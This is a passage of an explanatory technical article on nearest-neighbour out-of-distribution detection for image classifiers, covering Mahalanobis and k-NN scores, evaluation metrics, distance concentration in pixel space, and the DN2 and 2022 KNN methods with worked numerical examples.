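# Nearest-neighbour out-of-distribution detection in feature space and the inputs it misses

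## Judging an input by its distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system is in use, inputs that do not come from the distribution the system learned from. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list for any picture. A food classifier, for instance, will return the name of a dish when a user uploads a selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to motivate the problem. It also gives the more serious example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object that was absent from its training.

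Classifiers are ordinarily trained under the closed-world assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they have no way to answer "none of these". The usual fix is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector, which computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) is at least λ, the detector accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) and the system keeps the classifier's label. If the score is lower, the detector flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the system can decline to answer or refer the case to a person.

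Detectors differ mainly in how they compute S. Distance-based detectors assume that an unfamiliar input will lie far from the training data. Their designers must still choose how to define "far" and which space to measure it in.

### What counts as out of distribution

After training, a system may encounter new classes, which is called semantic shift, as when a bicycle appears in front of a system that has no bicycle class. The known classes can also look different, which is called covariate shift, as when a system trained on daytime streets runs at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), which gives both examples, treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show either or both. If X is the image and Y is its label, semantic shift changes P(Y), because labels occur that had probability zero in training. Covariate shift changes P(X) while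 the set of labels stays the same.

Researchers agree that new classes are OOD, but Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that there is no consensus on altered images of known classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, count such images as ID because a good classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, disagree when the images are medical. They argue that ink or another artefact can hide the visual cues that a diagnosis rests on, in which case a correct label is luck and the system should discard the image. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a compromise called failure detection, which counts an altered image as ID only when the classifier labels it correctly. This suits anyone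 who wants to stop wrong answers, but it means the same photograph can be ID for a strong classifier and OOD for a weak one.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. As is common, they simulate unknown inputs with images whose labels don't overlap with the training labels, and OOD without qualification refers to such inputs.

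Researchers also grade OOD inputs from near to far. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also looking markedly different. In practice, the criteria vary. For classifiers of small object photographs, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. For a classifier with a thousand varied classes, they found no clear way to rank unfamiliar images by meaning, so they measured how well existing detectors did on each collection and put the hard ones in the near group. This is a sensible way to grade a benchmark, but it makes near OOD harder to detect by definition, so that difficulty cannot count as a finding. Anthony and colleagues decline to set an absolute boundary between ID and OOD because, they argue, anyone who could draw one in advance would already have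 a perfect detector.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters a network as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The penultimate layer, just before the output, produces a vector f(x) whose entries are the features of the image. Sun and colleagues use a ResNet-18 for images of this size, and its feature vector has 512 entries.

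The output layer does comparatively little. For each class c it holds a weight vector w and a constant b, and it computes one class score, or logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top f(x) + b_{c'})}$$

This last step only computes weighted sums and normalises them, so by the penultimate layer the network must already have placed images of different classes in regions that flat boundaries can divide. Two photographs of trucks may have almost no pixel values in common and still have similar features.

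The training objective, most commonly the cross-entropy loss, shapes those features. For a training image with true label y, the loss is −log P(y | x). It is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Training adjusts the weights of all layers to reduce the average loss, so it favours features that help to tell the training classes apart.

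Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that help distinguish its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to distinguish trucks from cars. Its training does not require it to represent the ways a dog differs from both, and if the dog matches the features that identify trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck. This can produce feature overlap, in which the features of OOD inputs lie among those of the training data, so no score computed from the features can separate them.

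### Confidence and distance as scores

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the largest of the softmax probabilities as the score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c P(y=c \mid x)$$

This maximum softmax probability requires no extra computation. However, softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and the exponential turns modest leads into large ones. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the leading class a probability of about 94%, and doubling them raises it to 99.7%. Adding 10 to all three changes nothing, because only the differences between logits count. The maximum therefore measures how strongly the evidence favours one known class over the others, not whether the input fits any of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel accept that the probability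 is misleading when read by itself as confidence. Their detector only needs OOD inputs to tend to get lower maxima than inputs the classifier labels correctly.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, preferred to leave the output aside. An abnormal input can lie a long way from the boundary between classes, and so receive high confidence, while being equally far from every training image. They therefore went back one layer and measured distance there. From the training features they compute a mean μ for each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share and which records how much the features vary around their class means, and in which directions. The score is

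$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. Because it is negated, taking the maximum over classes selects the closest one. The inverse covariance matrix rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first feature adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. With squared Euclidean distance, either deviation would add 4.

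The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" follow this pattern. They support the assumption by showing algebraically that features distributed this way would give class probabilities with exactly the softmax form. But many other arrangements of features are also compatible with a softmax output, so this result makes the assumption possible without making it probable.

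The k-NN distance dispenses with means and clouds. Take the vectors of all n training examples and sort them by their Euclidean distance from the test vector z*, so that z₍₁₎ is the closest and z₍ₖ₎ the k-th closest. Then

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

and the score is −rₖ, so that once again a higher value means more like the training data. The number k guards against strays. Let the training points be 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and let the test point be 9. Its nearest neighbour is only 1 away, which looks reassuring, but that neighbour is itself an oddity. The second-nearest point is 7 away. For a test point at 1.5, both distances are 0.5. With k = 2 the detector separates the two test points clearly, and with k = 1 it hardly does.

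The vectors in this definition need not be features. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that deviation can be measured on raw pixels or in a network's learned space, and that an input may deviate little in the first and a lot in the second. The KNN detector of Sun and colleagues scales each penultimate-layer feature vector to length one, then thresholds the k-NN distance between these vectors.

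The Mahalanobis and k-NN distances can disagree when the features of a class don't form a single compact cloud. If they form two clumps, their mean falls in the empty gap between them. An OOD input that lands in the gap then has a very small Mahalanobis distance, but its k-NN distance is large because no training example is nearby. The k-NN method needs more storage, however. For ten classes and 512 features, the Mahalanobis score needs ten means and one covariance matrix, about 267,000 numbers. A k-NN search over 50,000 training images needs all of their features, which is 25.6 million numbers.

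### Measuring how well a detector works

Any such score needs a threshold for deciding which inputs to accept. Sun and colleagues set it so that a high fraction of ID data passes, typically 95%, which requires no OOD examples. FPR95, the false positive rate at the 95% setting, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, so lower is better. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly drawn OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

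Here are invented k-NN distances for ten ID and ten OOD inputs. The scores are the same numbers with a minus sign.

| Inputs | k-NN distances, in increasing order |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.28, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 |

Pairing each ID input with each OOD input gives 100 pairs. The OOD input at 0.28 is farther out than seven of the ID inputs. Each of the four from 0.40 to 0.55 is farther out than nine, and each of the remaining five is farther out than all ten. So 7 + 36 + 50 = 93 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 93%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. With only ten ID inputs, that means accepting all ten, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Five of the ten OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 50%.

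A detector can evidently score well on one measure and poorly on the other. The ID input at 0.60 is the main reason FPR95 is so high here. Moving it to 0.36 raises AUROC only from 93% to 97% but lowers FPR95 from 50% to 10%.

FPR95 can also mislead because papers differ on which class is positive. Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but when OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For the distances above, catching all ten OOD inputs means flagging every input at 0.28 or higher. That includes three ID inputs, so FPR95 is 30%, compared with 50% under the other convention.

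Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in deployment. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD and the detector rejects 5% of the ID inputs, it raises about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones, whatever its AUROC.

### The image sets

Experiments in this field use a few public image datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two most often used to train small networks, and Hugging Face hosts a description of the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset.

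- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck; 50,000 of them are for training.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of more than 600,000 small digit images, cropped from house numbers in Google Street View.
- MNIST consists of 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training.
- Textures contains images of textural patterns and serves almost always as OOD data.
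- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 as near OOD, and MNIST, SVHN and Textures as far OOD. They also use Places365, a set of scene photographs, after removing 1,305 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. CIFAR-100 is a demanding test partly because it and CIFAR-10 are both subsets of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, so a detector gets little help from differences in image quality or style and has to rely on what the pictures show.

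## Why searching raw pixels fails, and what pretrained features changed

A k-NN detector can run directly on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, without a network. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report measurements in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* that show how such a detector would behave. For every CIFAR-10 test image, they computed the Euclidean pixel distance to the closest training image, which is the k-NN distance with k = 1. They then repeated the search with damaged copies of the test images, covering 18 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The copies come from a public dataset, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), which contains the same 10,000 test images at each level of damage.

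| Damage | None | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 9.21 | 7.45 | 4.96 | 3.44 |
| Fog | 9.21 | 8.02 | 6.63 | 6.50 |
| Gaussian blur | 9.21 | 9.02 | 8.33 | 7.88 |
| JPEG compression | 9.21 | 9.20 | 9.16 | 9.13 |
| Gaussian noise | 9.21 | 9.46 | 10.13 | 10.58 |
| Impulse noise | 9.21 | 9.67 | 10.50 | 11.97 |

Clean test images are on average 9.21 from their nearest training image. Noise increases this distance, which makes the images easier to detect, but fog, blur and low contrast reduce it. At the highest severity, ten of the 18 kinds of damage bring the average below 9.21. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the average is 9.18 for clean images and 3.41 at the lowest contrast.

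A pixel-space detector would therefore rate many damaged pictures as more normal than the originals. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean images would probably accept nearly all of the low-contrast ones. This is a flaw whether or not damaged pictures count as OOD, because a picture of a truck should not score as more familiar when it loses contrast.

The results differ for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Clean images there have an average distance of 58.92 from the training set, most of the damaged sets average between about 130 and 170, and only the three strongest contrast reductions fall below the clean figure. These numbers are hard to believe. The mildest JPEG compression gives 163.96, almost the same as the harshest at 163.98. By the triangle inequality, damage can't increase an image's distance from the training set by more than it moves the image, so even mild compression would have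 to move the average image by at least 105. A compressed photograph would then be nearly twice as far from its original as that original is from a different photograph. A mismatch in cropping or scaling between the clean and damaged sets would explain this more easily, so the CIFAR figures are safer to rely on.

### Why flat images end up close to everything

A short calculation explains the direction of the contrast effect. Let x be a test image and y a training image, each with D pixel values. Measure every value from the same average grey, and suppose that the two images are independent and that every value has variance σ². Reducing the contrast of x multiplies its values by some a between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance is then

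$$E\lVert ax-y\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(a^2E[x_i^2]-2aE[x_iy_i]+E[y_i^2]\right)=D\sigma^2(1+a^2)$$

The middle term vanishes because the images are independent and have mean zero. At full contrast the result is 2Dσ², half from variation in the test image and half from variation in the training image. Lowering the test image's contrast reduces only its own half, so it multiplies the distance by √((1 + a²)/2), which is 0.79 at half contrast and 0.71 when the test image is uniform grey.

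The measured fall, from 9.21 to 3.44, is a factor of 0.37, well past that limit. This is probably because the calculation describes an average training image, while the search picks the closest one. Suppose training images differ in contrast, and let s be the contrast of one image, with 1 as the usual value. Its squared distance from an ordinary test image is proportional to 1 + s², which stays above 1 however low its contrast is. Its squared distance from a uniform grey test image is proportional to s² alone. If the lowest-contrast training image has s = 0.3, the nearest distances are proportional to 1.04 for the ordinary test image and 0.3 for the grey one. A greyed-out test image can therefore have close neighbours among misty scenes and plain skies, which are much farther from a test image with normal contrast. This explanation is an inference, since Yang and colleagues did not report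 which training images their search returned.

Blur has a weaker version of the same effect, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine variation. Noise has the opposite effect, because independent noise with variance τ² adds Dτ² to the expected squared distance from every training image. The rise from 9.21 to 10.58 is an increase of about 27 in squared distance, or 0.0088 for each of the 3,072 values, which matches noise with a standard deviation of 0.09. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise looks like visible but modest grain. On the same scale, the clean average of 9.21 means that a test image typically differs from even its nearest training image by 0.17 per value, or 42 of the 255 brightness steps.

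Closeness in pixels is also a poor guide to what a picture shows. Yang and colleagues measured how often a classifier's label for an image matched the label of its nearest training image. For CIFAR-10 test images with the mildest Gaussian noise, the labels matched 34% of the time. The classifier was right on 88% of the images where they matched and on 70% of the others. When the classifier was right and the labels differed, the nearest training image belonged to the wrong class. This happened for 0.66 × 0.70, or 46%, of all images. In another 4%, the labels matched but were both wrong for the test image. So for at least half of these images, the nearest training image shows a different kind of object.

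They repeated the test in feature space, using the last layer of a separate network they had trained on the same classes. There the two labels agreed 89% of the time, and 78% of the shared labels were correct. The nearest neighbour therefore had the right class for at least 69% of the images, compared with at most 50% in pixel space.

### Distance concentration

A common explanation for why nearest-neighbour methods fail on images is that images have so many dimensions. Under certain conditions, adding dimensions makes the distances from a point to all other points more alike, an effect called distance concentration.

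If two points have D independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the difference in each coordinate has variance 2. The squared distance between the points therefore has mean 2D and standard deviation √(8D). For D = 3,072 these are 6,144 and about 157, so the distance averages about 78 with a standard deviation of about 1. In three dimensions the standard deviation is also about 1, but the average distance is only 2.3. With 50,000 training points drawn this way in 3,072 dimensions, a typical test point would have its nearest neighbour at a distance of about 75 and its farthest at about 82.

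Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general form of this result. Let d be the distance between a random query point and a random data point with m coordinates, and let p be any fixed positive number. Their condition is that the variance of dᵖ, relative to the square of its mean, goes to zero:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d^p)}{(E[d^p])^2}=0$$

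Let d be the distance from the query to a data point, and suppose the relative variance of dᵖ (its variance divided by its squared mean) shrinks to zero as the dimension D grows. Then for any fixed number of data points and any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. The proof divides each dᵖ by its mean. The result has mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero, so it converges to 1. Since this holds for every data point, the largest and smallest values also converge to 1, and so does their ratio. In the normal example, with p = 2, the relative variance is 2/D.

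Independent, identically distributed coordinates meet the condition if the relevant moments are finite and the query does not depend on the data. Distances can also concentrate without independence, as in an example from Beyer and colleagues where every coordinate is correlated with every other. The condition fails if all the coordinates of a point are equal, because the points then lie on a line however many coordinates there are.

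The theorem concerns a limit, so they also ran simulations with a million points to see how fast the effect sets in. With one uniformly distributed coordinate, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten coordinates, that ratio fell by six orders of magnitude, and with 20 it was only about four. Points on a plane behaved like low-dimensional data even when the plane was in a 100-dimensional space.

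Some outliers remain detectable despite concentration. In the normal example, lowering the contrast of a test point by 10% reduces its average distance from the training points from 78.4 to 74.6, a drop of nearly four times the spread. Shifting ten of its coordinates by 2 each increases the average distance by only about 0.26. A distance summed over thousands of coordinates changes a lot when all of them change slightly, but hardly at all when a few change a lot. In pictures, lighting and haze can slightly change every pixel, while a differently shaped ear could greatly change just a few.

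### Why real images are less extreme

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a photograph contains far fewer than 3,072 independent quantities. This matters because adding redundant coordinates can leave relative distances unchanged. For example, doubling the width and height of every image by copying each pixel into a block of four quadruples both the number of coordinates and every squared distance, so the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stays the same.

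Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They proved the converse of the 1999 result: given a large enough sample, distances can concentrate only if their relative variance goes to zero. For Euclidean distance, the relative variance of a vector's squared length is

$$\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(x_i^2,x_j^2)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}E[x_i^2]\,E[x_j^2]}$$

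Both sums run over m² pairs of coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, only the m terms with i = j are nonzero in the numerator, so the ratio falls roughly as 1/m. If a substantial share of the pairs are correlated, and the positive and negative terms do not cancel, the numerator grows as fast as the denominator and the ratio stays above zero.

Durrant and Kabán showed that when a few hidden factors plus independent noise generate all the coordinates, distances stay spread out if the factors' total contribution grows at least as fast as the number of coordinates. For example, if one normally distributed factor contributes equally to every coordinate, the relative variance tends to 2 without noise and to 0.5 with noise as strong as the factor, whereas with noise alone it tends to 0. They tested their ideas on text and gene data, not photographs, but overall brightness is an obvious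 candidate for a factor that affects every pixel.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many variables it would take to describe image datasets. Their estimator uses the distances T₁, T₂ and so on from an image to its successive nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m_k=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

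In a high-dimensional space, volume grows quickly with radius, so the second and third neighbours lie only slightly farther out than the first. For example, invented distances of 9.0, 9.5 and 10.0 give an estimated dimension of about 13. Pope and colleagues obtained estimates of 13 for CIFAR-10 with k = 3 and 26 with k = 20. For ImageNet, which has 150,528 values per image, their estimates were between 26 and 43. To check the estimator, they applied it to artificial photographs generated from at most ten free variables, and the estimates settled around ten.

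Such estimates depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to 784-pixel images of the handwritten digit 1 and got results from 7.9 to 84.7. For photographs of a sculpted face, where the dimension should be 3 because only camera position and lighting varied, the results ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. All of these figures are still far below the number of pixels. If CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 20 dimensions, its distances are compressed, but much less than they would be with 3,072 independent values. In that case, compression alone does not explain why pixel search fails.

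### The same search on ImageNet features

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, kept the nearest-neighbour search and replaced the pixels. Their method, DN2, uses a ResNet with 101 layers that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. It enlarges each image to suit that network and records the features that come out of its final pooling layer. It does not train the network any further. For a test image y with features f(y), the anomaly score is the mean squared distance to the k nearest training vectors, a set written Nₖ:

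$$d(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\in N_k(f(y))}\lVert f-f(y)\rVert^2$$

This differs slightly from the k-NN distance used so far because it averages the distances to all k neighbours instead of using only the distance to the kth. The choice of k made little difference, though two neighbours usually worked best.

The main test was one-class detection on CIFAR-10. One class counted as normal and supplied 5,000 training images, and the detector had to separate new images of that class from images of the other nine. Each class served as the normal one in turn. DN2 reached an average AUROC of 92.5%, ranging from 85.5% for both birds and cats to 97.7% for automobiles. The best competing method, which trains a network to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted, reached 90.1%.

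Bergman and colleagues also list a pixel-based result of 62.0% from a one-class support vector machine, which fits a single boundary around the normal data. It scored 77.3% for deer and 74.1% for frogs but only about 51% for automobiles, dogs and trucks. A plausible reason is that photographs of deer and frogs often have similar, fairly even backgrounds, which a comparison of pixels can pick up. Bergman and colleagues say only that nearest-neighbour search over raw images, a different method, does not perform well.

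Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis (2020), in *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder*, ran the one-class test with a single-nearest-neighbour search, first on raw pixels and then on features from two autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, and they trained theirs only on images of the normal class. One had a plain design, and the other combined filters of several sizes, as the Inception family of classifiers does. The table also includes DN2's results. All figures are average AUROC in per cent, and the CIFAR-100 test uses that dataset's 20 broad groups of classes.

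| Dataset | Raw pixels | Plain autoencoder | Inception-like autoencoder | ImageNet features (DN2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.4 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 69.6 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 67.0 | 89.3 |

The first three columns use approximate distances. To save time, Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis cut each training vector into 32 pieces and replaced each piece with the closest of 16 prototypes. On features from their Inception-like network, this changed the CIFAR-10 result only from 68.3% to 69.6%. They give no exact-distance result for raw pixels, where each prototype replaces 96 values, so the error in the 59.6% may be somewhat larger. An error of a few points would still leave it far below 92.5%.

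### What made the difference

Searching raw pixels works well on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Each image shows a single object centred on a plain background, so a given pixel plays a similar role in every image. For example, the strokes of a 1 and a 0 cover different pixels. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, a truck may be red or white, near or distant, and seen from any side. A large number of dimensions alone does not make pixel search fail. MNIST images have 784 pixel values, far more than the 20 dimensions at which the simulated distances were already crowded together, yet the search reaches 94.7%.

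Reducing the number of coordinates is not enough to make nearest-neighbour search work either. The plain autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 128 and gains one percentage point. Because it is trained to reconstruct the image, it keeps whatever helps with that, including background and lighting. The ResNet-101 features used by DN2 have 2,048 dimensions, 16 times as many, and do better by more than 30 points. They come from a network trained to distinguish kinds of object.

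*CF-OOD*, by Angiulli, Fassetti and Zupi, provides further evidence that concentration is not the whole problem. Its detector is designed to withstand concentration by using ranks instead of distances. The score of an input x is the smallest neighbourhood size k, as a fraction of the reference set, at which x is among the k nearest neighbours of at least a chosen share of the reference points. Squeezing all distances together leaves their order unchanged, so the score does not simply shrink with them. Yet the scores of ID and OOD inputs still largely overlap in the original input space, while they become clearly distinct in a network's feature space.

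The nearest-neighbour rule contributed little to DN2's success. To speed up the search, Bergman and colleagues replaced the training features of each normal class with a few cluster centres. With one centre, the score is the distance to the class mean, and the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91.9%, compared with 92.5% for the full search. On pixels, the one-class support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour search also gave similar results, 62.0% and 59.6%. Switching from pixels to ImageNet features raised AUROC by about 30 points, far more than changing the rule did in either case.

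Beyer and colleagues had already noted that nearest neighbours remain meaningful in high dimensions when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. Pretrained features fit this exception. Training a classifier encourages such clusters, and two-dimensional plots of the DN2 features show each normal class in a fairly compact region. A normal test image then has close neighbours, while an image of another class should land outside the cluster and have none.

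The comparison with earlier methods is somewhat uneven. ImageNet's labels include many breeds of dog, several kinds of cat, and trucks and aircraft, so the network had already learned to recognise many of the objects used as anomalies in the test, while the autoencoders were trained on only the normal class. Bergman and colleagues consider it a purely philosophical question whether this counts as supervision, since such networks are free to download. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to use the detector, but the CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks about how well the method detects objects that nobody has ever labelled.

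Their tests on less familiar material partly answer this objection. DN2 reached 92.2% on aerial photographs, compared with 83.2% for a method based on recognising rotations. On microscope images of white blood cells, with only a few tens of images per class, it reached 82.9% against 60.5%. Neither kind of picture has a natural upright position, which makes rotation a poor training task for both, so these gaps partly reflect a weak competitor. But DN2's scores show that ImageNet features carry over, with some loss, to pictures unlike those in ImageNet. Bergman and colleagues expect a larger loss on images that have no similarity to ImageNet.

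Because DN2 trains nothing, it also needs few examples, and it detected anomalies accurately with as few as ten normal images. Unlabelled anomalies in the training set do more harm than a shortage of normal images, since each can be a close neighbour for others of its kind. Bergman and colleagues therefore compute the k-NN distance of each training image to the rest and discard the half with the largest distances. This clearly reduced the harm, but it also discarded many normal images.

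### When several classes count as normal

One-class detection is easier than detecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier trained on many classes. Bergman and colleagues therefore reversed the test, treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous. The average AUROC of their nearest-neighbour method fell from 92.5% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.3% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100. A competing method that recognises geometric transformations also fell, from 86.0% to 61.7% on CIFAR-10, so the reversed task is harder for more than one kind of detector.

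Part of the drop follows from the definition of the score, because adding training images can never increase the distance to the k nearest neighbours. A normal test image usually has close neighbours in its own class, so eight additional classes change its score very little. But a cat has no class of its own in the training set, so its score falls once the training set includes dogs.

Averaging AUROC over anomalies also hides hard cases in the one-class test. If dogs are the normal class and the detector scores 60% against cats and 97% against each of the other eight classes, the average is still 93%. In the reversed test, cats are the only anomaly and dogs are among the normal classes, so there are no aeroplanes or trucks to raise the average. DN2 also had no labels for the nine normal classes, and its features came from ImageNet training alone, without being adjusted to separate those classes.

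## The 2022 method: searching penultimate-layer features

Unlike DN2's network, a classifier in use has already learned to separate its own classes, so Sun and colleagues search its penultimate-layer features. They report that searching the unscaled features works badly. The method became competitive once they scaled every feature vector to length one, and it improved again when they trained the network with a loss that compares images directly. In their tables, KNN is the detector on a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and KNN+ is the same search on a network trained with the other loss.

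### The algorithm

The preparation takes place once, after the classifier has finished training.

1. Run each of the n training images through the network and record its penultimate feature vector f(x).
2. Divide each vector by its own length, which gives z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖₂.
3. Store all n of these vectors.
4. Pick the number k and set the threshold λ on ID images, usually to accept 95% of them.

Each new image then goes through three steps.

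1. Compute its feature vector and divide it by its length to get z*.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from z* to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest, rₖ(z*).
3. Accept the image as ID if −rₖ(z*) is at least λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

The threshold should come from ID images outside the stored set. A stored image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a threshold computed from the training images would be too strict for new ones.

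The search does not use class labels, so the k neighbours may come from several classes. The method also does not need the inverse covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis score, which Sun and colleagues note can be numerically unstable.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a network has only two features and has learned to tell trucks from cars. The detector has stored three images of each class, and three new images arrive.

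| Image | Features | Length | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored truck A | (10, 0) | 10 | (1, 0) |
| Stored truck B | (9.6, 2.8) | 10 | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Stored truck C | (12, 5) | 13 | (0.92, 0.38) |
| Stored car A | (0, 10) | 10 | (0, 1) |
| Stored car B | (2.8, 9.6) | 10 | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Stored car C | (5, 12) | 13 | (0.38, 0.92) |
| New truck | (8, 1.8) | 8.2 | (0.98, 0.22) |
| New horse | (3, 3) | 4.2 | (0.71, 0.71) |
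| New dog | (7.2, 2.1) | 7.5 | (0.96, 0.28) |

If k = 2 and 95% of held-out trucks and cars lie within 0.30 of their second-nearest neighbour, the threshold λ is −0.30.

The new truck is 0.06 from truck B, 0.17 from truck C and 0.22 from truck A. Its second-smallest distance is 0.17, so the detector accepts it. The horse lies halfway between the two classes, 0.39 from truck C and 0.39 from car C, and the detector flags it.

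The dog's feature vector points in the same direction as truck B's. Its distances to the stored trucks are 0, 0.11 and 0.28, so its second-smallest distance is 0.11. The detector accepts the dog, and the classifier calls it a truck. The dog scores as more typical than the real truck, so no threshold could reject the dog and keep the truck. The search found the right neighbours, but the network had already given the dog the features of a truck, a small-scale example of feature overlap.

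### Why the features need a common length

The distance between two feature vectors u and v depends on their lengths as well as on the angle θ between them:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

If both vectors have length one, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos θ. The nearest vector is then the one at the smallest angle, so searching normalised features is the same as searching by cosine, as Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++*. The features of a standard ResNet are never negative, so the angle is at most 90° and the distance at most √2 (about 1.41).

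Cross-entropy training encourages long feature vectors. Apart from the constants b, doubling the length of f(x) doubles every logit, which lowers the loss whenever the correct class has the largest logit. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes the loss as forcing feature vectors to be large, and *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that longer features have larger logits and higher class probabilities. This pressure comes only from the training images. According to *DAVIS* (2026), OOD images tend to produce weaker and more uniform activations. Sun and colleagues likewise found that ImageNet images had longer feature vectors than images from Textures.

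They argue that this makes a search on unnormalised features unreliable, because longer vectors are farther apart at the same angle. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 30° are 5.2 apart, whereas two of length 2 are only 1.0 apart. An ordinary ID image can therefore have a large k-NN distance.

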